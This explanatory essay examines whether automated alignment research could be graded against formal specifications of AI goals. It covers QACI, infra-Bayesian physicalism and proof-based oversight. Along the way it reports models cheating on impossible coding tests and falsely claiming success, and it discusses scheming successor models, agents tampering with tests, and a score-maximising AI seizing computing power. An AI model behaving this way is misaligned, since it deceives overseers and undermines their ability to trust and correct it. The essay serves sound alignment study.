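# Grading automated alignment research against formal specifications of AI goals

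## Automated alignment research and why it is hard to judge

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Definitions vary, but a common one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should all match what its creators or operators intended. Casper and Mindermann add that most current work deals only with behaviour, because scientists still largely do not understand what goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. A typical project trains a language model in a new way and then tests whether it deceives its users less often.

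Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI agents do all or most of the work. An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a multi-step task with little human oversight. Agents can produce results faster than people can check them, and some of those results bear on whether a powerful AI is safe to release. Researchers therefore want a standard for telling good alignment research from bad. One proposal is to define mathematically what an AI should pursue or how it should behave, and to grade research by whether its product provably meets that definition.

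### What AI agents do in alignment research

In 2023, OpenAI planned to automate alignment research, although AI systems could not yet do much of it. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Jan Leike, who then helped to lead the effort, described AI taking over the team's work one type of task at a time, rather than replacing one employee at a time. Leike wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If people still have to do 1% of the work, a team can get through at most about 100 times as much as before, however fast the AI is. The work left to people therefore limits the team's pace, and judging the results is likely to stay with them longest.

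By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that Claude wrote almost all of the research code there, whereas a year earlier people had written most of it by hand. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly by itself, read most of the transcripts of model behaviour, and audited other models by trying to provoke them into misbehaving. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

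OpenAI reached a similar point later in the year. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will also work on alignment. For now, people at OpenAI set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

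In August 2026 Anthropic had agents train models to reduce ten common kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents made progress on all ten. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also says that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". Researchers can count particular failures, but those counts don't establish whether a body of research has made an AI trustworthy.

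### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Writing the code for an experiment is easy to grade because the code either passes its tests or fails them, and experts will agree which. Leike calls this a crisp task. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning that experts could disagree about the answer and have no procedure for settling who is right. For example, an agent might read a paper in which a new training method halves the rate of lying in a small model, and have to decide whether the method would work on a much larger one.

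Fuzzy tasks need not cause trouble if people can judge them reliably. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can train an AI on their answers. The worry is fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call these "hard-to-supervise" and take an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

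The two kinds of task are also hard to separate in practice. Automated red teaming, in which one AI attacks another to find its faults, has a crisp outcome, since an attack succeeds or fails, but it also involves several small fuzzy judgements. The attacking agent has to choose which faults to look for, build a setting in which they might appear, interpret what the other model did and decide what to report. Together, these judgements affect whether the experiment's results are meaningful.

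### Proxies and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built the fullest case that automated alignment research could mislead the people who rely on it. They imagine AI development as a series of agents. Agent N and a team of human researchers do the research needed to align a more capable successor, Agent N+1. Their work ends in what the four authors call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

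P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

An AI is scheming, as the term is used here, if it strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment of whether Agent N+1 is scheming might be a long structured argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the probability that it is not scheming is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.

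A high probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the assessments that assign a 99% probability turn out to be right. Because Agent N+1 will do the next round of research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that every agent in the program could honestly try its best and the assessment could still be wrong, leading the developer to believe the plan had succeeded when it had failed. They set aside failures that occur because an early agent sabotages the work or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent.

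One source of error is that nobody can measure alignment directly, because researchers would have to put an AI where it could cause serious harm and watch what it did. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, studies of "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have some fault) and warning signs in a model's internal activity. Researchers then have to judge how much these reveal about the AI in question. Research on making AI more capable mostly avoids this difficulty, because a team can repeatedly adjust a model's training and test it on a benchmark, and the benchmark score is close to what the team wants to improve.

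Combining the evidence is a second fuzzy task, and it can go wrong even if every individual result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But all ten may depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, for instance that a language model acts out a character it picked up in training. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers is undermined.

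A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that Agent N+1 initially has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and that each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers cut the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, which lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose that the ten papers share an assumption, and that a careful reader still sees a 10% chance that it is false and the papers show nothing. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%, which is about 50 times higher. Ten more papers of the same kind would barely change it, since nearly all of the 5% comes from the case in which the shared assumption is false.

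In practice, the assessor has no list of the assumptions that papers share. Some are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique. Others come from the agents' common training data or from the habits of the people who review them. The pattern of shared assumptions can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out is undermined at the same time. An assessor could try to simplify the task by having an agent pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

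### Why reviewers may miss the errors

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in research done by AI will be harder to catch.

The first difficulty is that developers optimise agents for human approval to a degree that no human researcher experiences. An agent trained this way learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so its remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. More training of the same sort could make these even harder to find.

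Agents also make mistakes that a person would not. An agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see the file name. A reviewer could easily fix this but might never think to check for it. Subtler leaks are also possible, because language models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues.

Automated researchers also lack independence from one another. Human science benefits from rival groups with different training and blind spots, whereas a thousand copies of one model share weights, training data and probably blind spots. The volume of their work makes it harder to judge, because an assessment that draws on thousands of results can contain more hidden connections between them, and reviewers in a hurry check less carefully. Finally, the methods needed to align an AI far more capable than people might depend on arguments that people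 cannot follow at all, in which case more reviewing would not help.

The point about optimisation has the most evidence behind it. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from the spring of 2026 in which developers gave their models coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. One would expect such errors from training that rewards the appearance of success. However, the testers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many like them are still fairly easy to catch. The claim about arguments beyond human understanding is still a prediction. They also don't offer an experiment that compares how often reviewers miss errors in human and in AI-made research, though they propose a step towards one, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection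 of papers and another team tries to find them.

### Why trial and error may not help

In most fields, researchers eventually find errors they missed. Someone builds on a false result, the new work fails, and people go back to see why. This process works even in psychology, though less well than in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test.

Whether it can work for alignment depends on how much harm a failed test does. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, also of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to patients. Griffin points out that a developer who wants an AI to make money can move gradually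 from safe tests to direct ones. It can start the AI with a pretend trading account, then give it a real one, then let it run a company. The developer learns real lessons at each stage and can bear the losses. With alignment, the most direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. The safe tests are all proxies, and one of the most tempting is among the least trustworthy: checking whether the research looks good to human evaluators.

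An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do hard fuzzy tasks well the first time. Training them on human ratings will not achieve that, because a good rating on these tasks does not show that the answer is right.

They see two other possibilities, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the skill carries over to designing better ones. But checking whether it does would require a way to grade the harder task. Developers could instead use scalable oversight, in which people judge difficult work with AI help, usually by splitting it into parts. Some of the parts would still be fuzzy, though, and existing methods have no good way of combining correlated probability estimates.

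Leike is more hopeful. He acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending a good part of the year on them. But he doubts this has to block automation, because researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. Where they can't, he suggests they could write a marking scheme, let agents optimise against it, and fix it whenever the agents found a loophole. He also thinks people won't have to check the work of a superintelligence, because they need only build an AI about as good as themselves at alignment research, and they can still read and understand what such an AI does.

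Anthropic's August experiments follow this approach. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose faults with public benchmarks, partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues' argument. They wanted to judge each fix by a score rather than rely on a fallible reviewer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this type of research "number-go-up".

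A benchmark removes the human reviewer from the marking, but people still have to judge which benchmark to use. Whether a test of honesty measures honesty is the sort of fuzzy question that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. They and Leike disagree mainly about how far good results on measurable problems, in models that people can still understand, will carry over to models that people cannot understand. Leike himself compares work on those later models to improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

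### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

Mathematicians and some programmers judge work by stating exactly what they want and then proving that they have it, rather than relying on benchmark scores or a reviewer's impression.

A formal specification is a statement of what a system must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. For any list L that is not empty, its answer m must meet two conditions:

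- m is in L;
- x ≤ m for every x in L.

Suppose the program reads the list from left to right and keeps the largest number so far. Testing it on a thousand lists shows that it works on those thousand, but a proof covers every list. After the first step, the program holds the largest number it has read. Each later step keeps this true, because the program replaces its number whenever the next one is larger and otherwise keeps it. So when it has read the whole list, it holds the largest number in the list, as the specification requires.

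A proof checker is a program that checks such an argument line by line. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker rejects the proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on whether the author was a person or an AI, how persuasive the argument sounds, or whether a human could have found it, which makes proof checkers attractive for research that people struggle to judge.

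But the checker can only compare the program with the specification it receives. If the programmer forgets the first condition and asks only that no number in the list be larger than m, a program that finds the largest number and adds one meets the specification. Given the list 3, 5, 4, it returns 6. The checker will accept a valid proof that this program satisfies the remaining condition.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification captures what people want. In this case verification succeeded, but nobody did the validation properly. Casper and Mindermann express the difference with the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

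Verification and validation are both hard for AI. On verification, Casper and Mindermann judge that formal methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave, though researchers are working on proofs about more limited things, such as the code an AI writes or the software that contains it. On validation, they point to chatbots that developers trained to give answers users approve of. That target was clear enough, but it was not what anyone wanted, and some of the chatbots learned to pander to users' opinions.

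To grade alignment research in the same way as the program above, people would need a formal goal in place of the two conditions on m, meaning a precise definition of what an AI should pursue or how it should behave. An agent could then submit a training method or an AI design with a proof that the resulting system meets the definition, and a proof checker would accept or reject the proof. A formal goal might make it possible to judge precisely whether research is good, or it might only move the imprecise part of the judgement into the choice of goal.

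## What a formal specification of an AI's goals is

A formal goal is a mathematical function that takes something an AI does or brings about and returns a score or a verdict. The input might be one of the AI's outputs, such as an essay or a command, a history of everything the AI has observed and done so far, or a state of the whole world. A score is a number, usually higher for better results, while a verdict is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Computer scientists call this description of a function's inputs and outputs its type.

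Writing down a function of the right type is easy. For example, one could score every essay by the number of commas in it. It is much harder to find a function that gives high scores to what people want and low scores to everything else, including things nobody has thought of.

The function has to be well defined, but nobody has to be able to compute it. For example, one function returns 1 for a computer program that eventually stops and 0 for a program that runs forever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no program can compute this function for every input. But every program either stops or doesn't, so the function always has a definite value, and people can often prove what it is in a particular case. A formal goal could likewise be impossible to compute in general and still be precise enough for people to prove things about it.

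*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the need for such a function. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic by analysing the algorithm inside it, without waiting for a catastrophe to occur in tests. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was very low. To do this, they need "something to align to", meaning a well-defined function, possibly a "slow and impractical" one, that assigns goodness scores to a model's outputs or perhaps to states of the world.

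### Rewards, benchmarks and constitutions

Developers already have several ways to tell a model what they want, and each of them differs from a formal goal.

A reward signal is a number that a model receives during training after it has acted. A person, another model or a test program assigns it, so the number depends on what that evaluator detects. Suppose an agent has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list, but it tampers with the tests so that they always pass and gets a high reward. If the goal is a formal specification of the program, the agent's code fails to meet the specification whether or not anyone notices the tampering.

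A formal goal assigns a value to every possible input, including situations nobody has tested, whereas a benchmark score covers only a fixed set of tasks.

A constitution, such as the one Anthropic wrote for Claude, describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. Readers must interpret words like "honest" and "harmful", so two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer complies. This flexibility helps in unexpected situations, but a proof checker cannot use a constitution because it contains no exact statement to prove.

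### Complete goals and single properties

Some researchers try to define everything an AI should pursue, while others define one property its behaviour should have, such as never stopping people from switching it off. A single property is much easier to write down, but it leaves most of the AI's behaviour open, so an AI that does nothing would satisfy the switch-off property.

With a complete goal, the risk is that it omits something people care about, which an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would then have no reason to preserve. The definition therefore has to cover everything of value, but the ARC researcher remarks that no concise set of mathematical rules has done a good job of capturing morality.

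For this reason, people who want a complete goal usually define it indirectly. They describe a method for finding out what is good and tell the AI to do whatever that method would select. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, someone who wants to drink from a glass, unaware that it contains poison, would not want to if they knew. "Extrapolated" refers to this kind of correction, and "coherent" means that the AI should act on corrected wishes that agree with one another.

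Coherent extrapolated volition is not yet a formal goal, because "people" and "knew more" have no mathematical definition. To formalise it, someone would first have to refer to actual human beings using only mathematics.

### How QACI refers to a person

In 2023, Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of the European nonprofit Orthogonal proposed a way to specify an AI's goal formally. *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sets out the mathematics of a "question-answer counterfactual interval", or QACI. A person opens a computer file that contains a question, thinks about it for a while and saves a file with an answer. The mathematics then defines what the person would have answered if the first file had contained a different question, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and this hypothetical answer determines the AI's goal.

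Leake and Persson's approach is attractive because they only have to define a computer file, which is an exact string of bits, and what would happen in the world if the file were different. They don't have to define a human being or human values.

This still requires a mathematical model of the world. Leake explains why in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between fictional characters. One character suggests telling the AI to act so that its future sensor readings look like a nice world. When another asks what would happen if an AI succeeded, the first realises that it would tamper with its sensors. Leake's solution is to describe the universe from the outside, with the AI somewhere in it, and define a good action in terms of that description.

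The definition begins with every universe that a certain kind of quantum computer could run from some initial state. It assigns a weight to each universe and to each of that universe's later states. Almost none of these universes is ours, so the definition must then find the question file.

As a toy example, suppose that the whole world is the string 0010110 and the question file is its third to fifth bits, 101. One program, f, splits the world into the file and the other four bits. A second program, g, puts them back together. Giving g the same four bits with a different question file, 011, shows what the world would look like with that question: 0001110.

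In a large world, the string 101 would appear by chance in many places, and a sufficiently contrived f could "find" it anywhere. Leake and Persson deal with this by using very long files and by giving more weight to pairs of programs that are simple and fast. They also give more weight when the altered world shares much of its past with the original, so that the replacement changes the file and little else.

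The question file alone might not be enough to pick out our world, so Leake and Persson add two very large data files. The developers make one before the question file and the other between making the question file and starting the AI. These might contain the AI's code, an explanation of QACI, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. The mathematics locates both in the same way as the question file, and requires the second to come later in time than the question file.

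Next, the formula runs the altered world forward and looks for a file with an answer. It does not need a copy of the answer the person actually gave, but it has to tell a genuine answer from bits that happen to look like one. Each answer therefore carries a signature, a long code calculated from the question and answer together. Calculating the signature has to take longer than a correct f or g would have time to run, which makes it hard for the search programs to invent an answer. The signature must also take too much computation for the AI to calculate, but not too much for people.

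One interval would hardly be enough time to work out what an AI should do with the world. But the answer is a piece of mathematics that can contain new questions to the same person. The person could write notes and ask for them to become the next question. In the next hypothetical interval, the same person reads the notes, continues the work and passes on a longer set. The chain can continue for as many intervals as the work requires, although only one actually took place.

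### The formula

The chain ends with a function that scores the AI's possible actions. Leake and Persson could instead have asked for a utility function, which scores whole worlds, but they saw no clear benefit in it.

Different universes and file locations can lead to different scoring functions, so the last step combines them. If one takes an average, which Leake and Persson suggest but mark as tentative, the result in slightly simplified notation is

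Score(a) = Σₕ w(h) · Σᵤ Nₕ(u) · u(a)

where

w(h) = P(α) · K(ξ) · L(γ₁) · L(γ₂) · L(γq).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a is an action, a string of bits that the AI could output.
- h is a hypothesis about which universe contains the files and where they are. It consists of α, ξ, γ₁, γ₂ and γq.
- w(h) is the weight of that hypothesis. It is zero if the second data file doesn't come after the question.
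- α is the initial state of a universe, including the rules by which it develops, and P(α) is its weight.
- ξ is information that all the searches can share, such as how to read the memory of a particular laptop. K(ξ) is larger when this information is simpler.
- γ₁, γ₂ and γq are the locations of the first data file, the second data file and the question. Strictly, each is a function that takes a replacement file and returns the world with that file in it.
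- L is the weight that the search gives to a location. It depends on α and ξ as well.
- u is a scoring function, which gives every action a number from 0 to 1.
- Nₕ(u) is the share of the hypothetical answers, by weight, that produce u if h is true. The shares add up to 1, as long as there is any valid answer.
- Σₕ and Σᵤ mean adding up over all hypotheses and all scoring functions.

Nₕ(u) introduces the counterfactual question. For each h, the specification replaces the original question with "return a good scoring of actions", locates the signed answers in the future of that altered world, and determines which scoring function each answer defines.

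Suppose there are only two hypotheses and two actions, "build" and "wait". The first hypothesis is correct and has weight 0.08. The person's answer under this hypothesis gives "build" a score of 0.9 and "wait" 0.3. The second hypothesis describes a strange world that happens to contain the same files. It has weight 0.02, and the person's answer under it gives "build" 0.1 and "wait" 1. The final score is 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.074 for "build" and 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.044 for "wait", so an AI that maximises the score will build.

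The AI outputs one action and stops. Leake expects this action to be a computer command that builds and starts a better AI, which then does the rest.

### Objections to QACI

Many people first object that no computer could simulate every possible universe. Leake replies that the AI only has to make good guesses. People can guess whether a friend is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle, even though an exact answer would require the entire history of the universe. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 post by a supporter of QACI, extends the argument by claiming that a very capable AI will learn what people value in any case, so the formula only has to refer to those values. The AI can then notice that the formula amounts to human values and pursue them directly.

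The supporter concedes that if the formula refers to something else, the AI will pursue that instead. The reply answers the worry about computing power, but it makes the correctness of the formula more important. That correctness is hard to check, because nobody can work out the QACI score of even one action to see whether it is sensible. By contrast, a programmer who isn't sure about the specification for the largest number in a list can try it on a few lists and will soon notice if a condition is missing.

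#### Finding the right world

The score also depends on the weight each universe gets before anyone looks at the evidence. If the strange world in the example above had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.02, "build" would score 0.092 and "wait" 0.224. The AI would then wait, although the person's answer in the real world favours building. One of Leake's characters raises this problem, asking what happens if the mathematics describes alien worlds instead of ours. The reply is that this problem is separate from building an AI that can make the guesses, and that researchers should solve each assuming they can solve the other. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't show that either problem has a solution. Leake and Persson chose their model of physics hoping it would not give our world a vanishingly small weight.

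Someone might also plant copies of the question file. For example, a powerful AI in the far future could create many of them in surroundings where the answers suited it. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by having the search choose the matching states closest in time. Otherwise they rely on the data files "being uniquely identifying enough". They don't prove that these measures work.

#### Whose answers count

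Even if the formula finds the right person, that person might have bad values. A commenter on the 2024 post asked about Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. Perhaps they had good values and made mistakes, or perhaps more thinking would never have led them to good values. QACI would have to handle both possibilities.

The supporter was 60% confident that Mao, Bankman-Fried and nearly everyone else would arrive at almost the same values if they were rational enough. If they would not, the supporter thought the choice of person was "a huge problem", but took some comfort in the likelihood that it would be an alignment researcher. This did not reassure the commenter, who would not trust even their own extrapolated values, because a person with control of the universe might come to want different things than they would in ordinary life. The commenter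 would rather design a social process that most people had good reason to trust, and have the AI follow that.

This disagreement is about ethics and psychology, and more precise mathematics would not settle it. QACI makes one person's answers decisive, and whoever adopts the formula has to decide whether that is acceptable.

#### Early mistakes and moral uncertainty

The commenter also worried that an AI might do something catastrophic before it was intelligent enough to understand its goal, and noted that Leake had listed this problem without offering a solution. The supporter thought an AI would probably be less prone to overconfidence than people, but was unwilling to "stake the fate of the universe" on it and suggested adding some rule against doing harm.

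They also disagreed about moral uncertainty, or how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. The supporter expected an AI with the right goal to handle it better than people could, by choosing the action with the best average result across the theories. The commenter replied that some moral theories reject such averaging, and that philosophers disagree on how to compare the others. The supporter thought the theories that reject averaging were almost certainly wrong, and proposed limiting how much any one theory could count.

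The last step of QACI has to combine scoring functions that may conflict. Besides averaging, Leake and Persson consider a bargaining method that would make it harder to increase one scoring function's influence through threats against another. The two methods could lead to different actions, and the choice between them is partly a moral one.

A goal also does nothing unless someone builds an AI that pursues it. Leake assumes an AI that tries only to find the highest-scoring action. As one of the characters admits, such an AI would kill everyone to get more computing power if it could. The developers would therefore have to confine it so that it could affect the world only through its chosen action.

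### A theory in which more is always better

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, and Alex Appel have worked on another way to define goals about the world. Their work shows that writing out the mathematics can expose a consequence nobody wanted.

Infra-Bayesianism starts from the premise that an AI is smaller than the world it lives in, so it cannot hold a complete and correct description of that world. Kosoy told Filan (2022) in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that she and her colleagues developed the theory for this kind of situation. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and doesn't treat any of them as more likely than the others. It chooses the action whose worst expected loss across the set is lowest, where a loss is a score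 for which lower is better.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies this idea to goals. In this theory, the loss depends on which computations the universe carries out, and a person's experience counts as a computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses 7 × 9 to explain what carrying out a computation means. The universe computes 7 × 9 when something in the physical world would be different if the answer were different. This happens when someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

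More formally, a loss function L(γ, α) has two inputs. The first, γ, is a list that gives a result for every computation under consideration. The second, α, is the set of all such lists compatible with what happens in the physical world. The universe carries out a computation if every list in α gives the same result for it, so a smaller α means more computations take place.

One advantage of this type is that it is the same for every agent. Researchers usually define an agent's goal in terms of its own actions and observations. A person and an AI have different actions and observations, so it is difficult even to state that they have the same goal. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, they have the same goal if they have the same function L.

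The problem came from the bridge transform, a step that turns an agent's beliefs about physics into beliefs about which computations take place. In the original version, the agent could conclude with certainty that a computation was taking place, but it could never rule one out, because a closer look at the world might still reveal it somewhere.

The agent plans for the worst case, which gives it a reason to create good experiences but not to prevent bad ones. Suppose that a certain computation is a person in agony, with a loss of 10 if it takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can never rule out that the computation takes place, so its worst-case loss is 10 whatever it does, and it has no reason to prevent the agony. If the computation is instead a happy person, with a loss of 0 if it takes place and 10 if it doesn't, the agent can reduce its worst-case loss from 10 to 0 by making sure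 that this person exists.

Under the monotonicity principle, more computations running in the universe can never increase the loss, other things being equal. So the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse. Most people would disagree, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel discussed the problem at length when they published the theory, and considered accepting the result as one option. The problem would have been hard to spot in an English description. "The AI should care about which experiences take place" sounds reasonable, and the fault came from a technical rule about what an agent may believe, not from any statement about values.

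About three years later, Ogren presented a repair whose mathematics Kosoy had worked out. The new bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the fewest computations take place, given the agent's beliefs about physics. An agent can now conclude that something is not happening, so it can have a reason to prevent agony.

But with this repair, learning more about the world can add an entry to an agent's list of possibilities, when it should make the list shorter. Ogren gives an example with a single computation that has two possible results. An agent that knows nothing about the result concludes that the computation isn't taking place. If it then rules out one of the results, it concludes that the computation is taking place, a possibility it had excluded. Kosoy and Appel had foreseen this problem in a similar repair and expected it to interfere with learning.

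### Where the work stands in 2026

Nobody has yet produced a complete formal goal ready for use in grading research. When Orthogonal introduced itself, it expected significant progress within "months to years". Leake and Persson's published version of QACI has gaps. For example, they list the properties that the signature calculation should have but don't provide a calculation that has them. No finished version appears to have followed.

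Kosoy's work is more active. She leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL, which aims to prove that methods of aligning AI work under clearly stated assumptions. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her funding request to hire a third researcher, names one candidate method, Physicalist Superimitation, which builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism. The request raised no money, but CORAL has since become a separate organisation with new funding, according to ALTER (2025), the Israeli nonprofit where it began.

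The papers that Kosoy announced in 2025 are about how agents learn, which Ogren also sees as the biggest gap in the theory. To prove that an agent is safe, researchers would need a limit on how much worse it does than the best possible agent while it is learning. Researchers have not yet settled on a definition of "worse" that would make such a proof possible for agents with goals of Kosoy and Appel's type.

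ARC has barely begun searching for something to align an AI to, and a researcher there calls this the most neglected part of the organisation's plan. The version that seems most plausible to the researcher is more modest than coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would keep its user safe, help the user learn about the world, and leave hard questions to the user's future self. Even this requires a mathematical way to distinguish an AI that improves the world from one that only convinces its user that the world has improved. The researcher expects ARC won't be able to test any solution for years.

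## The argument for grading research against a formal goal

Nobody has a complete formal goal yet, but the case for grading research against one doesn't depend on QACI or any other particular proposal. It needs six premises:

1. People can write a formal goal.
2. The goal matches what people want.
3. The goal's assumptions about the world hold.
4. Checking research against the goal is cheaper and more reliable than judging the research directly.
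5. The grade stays valid when AI systems optimise for a high grade.
6. Enough alignment research produces something that the goal can grade.

Reviewers would keep judging research as they do now if nobody could write a formal goal, since there would be nothing to prove, or if checking a submission cost more than an expert's review. If little alignment research produces something that can be graded against a formal goal, the method might work perfectly but only on a small part of the field. For example, reviewers might be able to grade a new training method this way but not a study of whether small models lie for the same reasons as large ones. In all these cases, people would at least know that the method wasn't helping them.

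Other failures are harder to notice because the proofs still pass. If the goal doesn't match what people want, the checker will accept systems like the program that returned 6 as the largest number in the list 3, 5, 4. If an assumption about the world is false, a valid proof can fail to apply to the real system. For example, a proof that a robot arm always stops before it hits someone might assume that the brakes work, so it no longer guarantees that the arm will stop once they have worn out. The grade may also be a good guide at first and become a bad one under optimisation, as agents learn what scores well.

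If the goal matched people's wishes perfectly, the assumptions held and the checker had no bugs, optimisation would do no harm, because an agent could get a high grade only by producing what people want. But a real goal will probably be an approximation. Suppose it gives the right result for 999 of every 1,000 designs that researchers would ordinarily think of. An agent that searches millions of designs for one with an easy proof isn't picking at random, so its chance of choosing one of the exceptions could be much higher than 1 in 1,000.

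### Leike's once-and-for-all solution

Jan Leike described a plan much like this in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022). He expected researchers to start by trying to keep up with each new generation of AI. Eventually they might find a solution that works for AI of any capability, although he didn't know whether one exists.

Such a solution would begin with a formal theory of alignment, which defines what it means for a system to be aligned with its user. Any statement in the theory about a particular system would be either true or false, and a theorem prover could check it. Leike wanted a definition that researchers generally agree with and that covers tasks the user can't understand, copes with inconsistent and biased preferences, and extends to many people and many AIs. He had nothing like this and wasn't sure how to approach it. He thought the closest existing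 work was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to serve a person's goal while learning the goal from the person's behaviour, but it failed most of his requirements.

With a formal definition of the goal, people could in theory search automatically for algorithms that meet it better. Leike pointed out that an automated researcher could use techniques that no human would have devised. A proof checker could grade these techniques even if human reviewers couldn't follow them.

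Leike kept the definition of alignment separate from the question of whose values an AI should serve. A theory could be right about what it means to serve someone's values and still be given the wrong values. He therefore wanted a process for finding out what humanity values, in which everyone has equal power over the outcome and no company or country is in charge. He accepted that perhaps no process could meet all his requirements. A capable AI could perhaps predict the outcome at much lower cost, but he expected most people wouldn't regard the prediction as legitimate.

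Finally, someone would have to prove the theorem "this system is fully aligned", which Leike called "incredibly difficult". The theorem has to describe the system, which takes at least 175 gigabytes for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 can receive about 10^10,000 different inputs, most of them random noise, and the proof has to cover the rare cases as well as the common ones. The values might be stored in another neural network that had learned them imperfectly, and the proof would then only compare the two networks. At the time, the best methods could prove that tiny changes to a picture wouldn't affect a small image classifier. Leike thought a practical proof might require people to understand every neuron in a model and use that knowledge to write a much shorter argument.

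The agent that submits the research has to find the proof, so people benefit as long as the proof is easy to check. But if no agent can find proofs about large models, every submission fails and the grades don't distinguish good research from bad.

### Proofs about an AI's work

Max von Hippel, a computer scientist and co-founder of a company that works on formalising informal statements, avoids this difficulty by asking for proofs about what an AI produces. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (von Hippel, 2026) takes the term "scalable formal oversight" from Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono, who coined it for a family of such ideas, including the Guaranteed Safe AI framework. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a shorter statement of the programme, von Hippel gives the example of an AI that writes a calculator app. People also ask the AI to prove that the app has no security holes or unintended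 behaviour, then run the proof through a checker, so they don't need a theorem about the AI's billions of parameters.

Von Hippel's case depends on proofs becoming easy to produce. People have found formal methods hard to use, but AI systems can now write proofs as well as code. He also values proofs because they are equally reliable whichever model wrote them, whereas he doesn't trust one language model to judge another.

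He acknowledges that code can meet every stated requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to rule out, and that a very capable AI might find a bug in the proof checker. Some harms also have nothing to do with a provable property. For example, a proof won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

Von Hippel thinks the root problem is specification, which he calls "exceedingly difficult, even for experts". He thinks nobody has come close to making it easy and doubts the programme can work until somebody does. Specifications also change during a project, because agents discover faults in the original. If people revised a formal goal this way, they would have to regrade earlier research.

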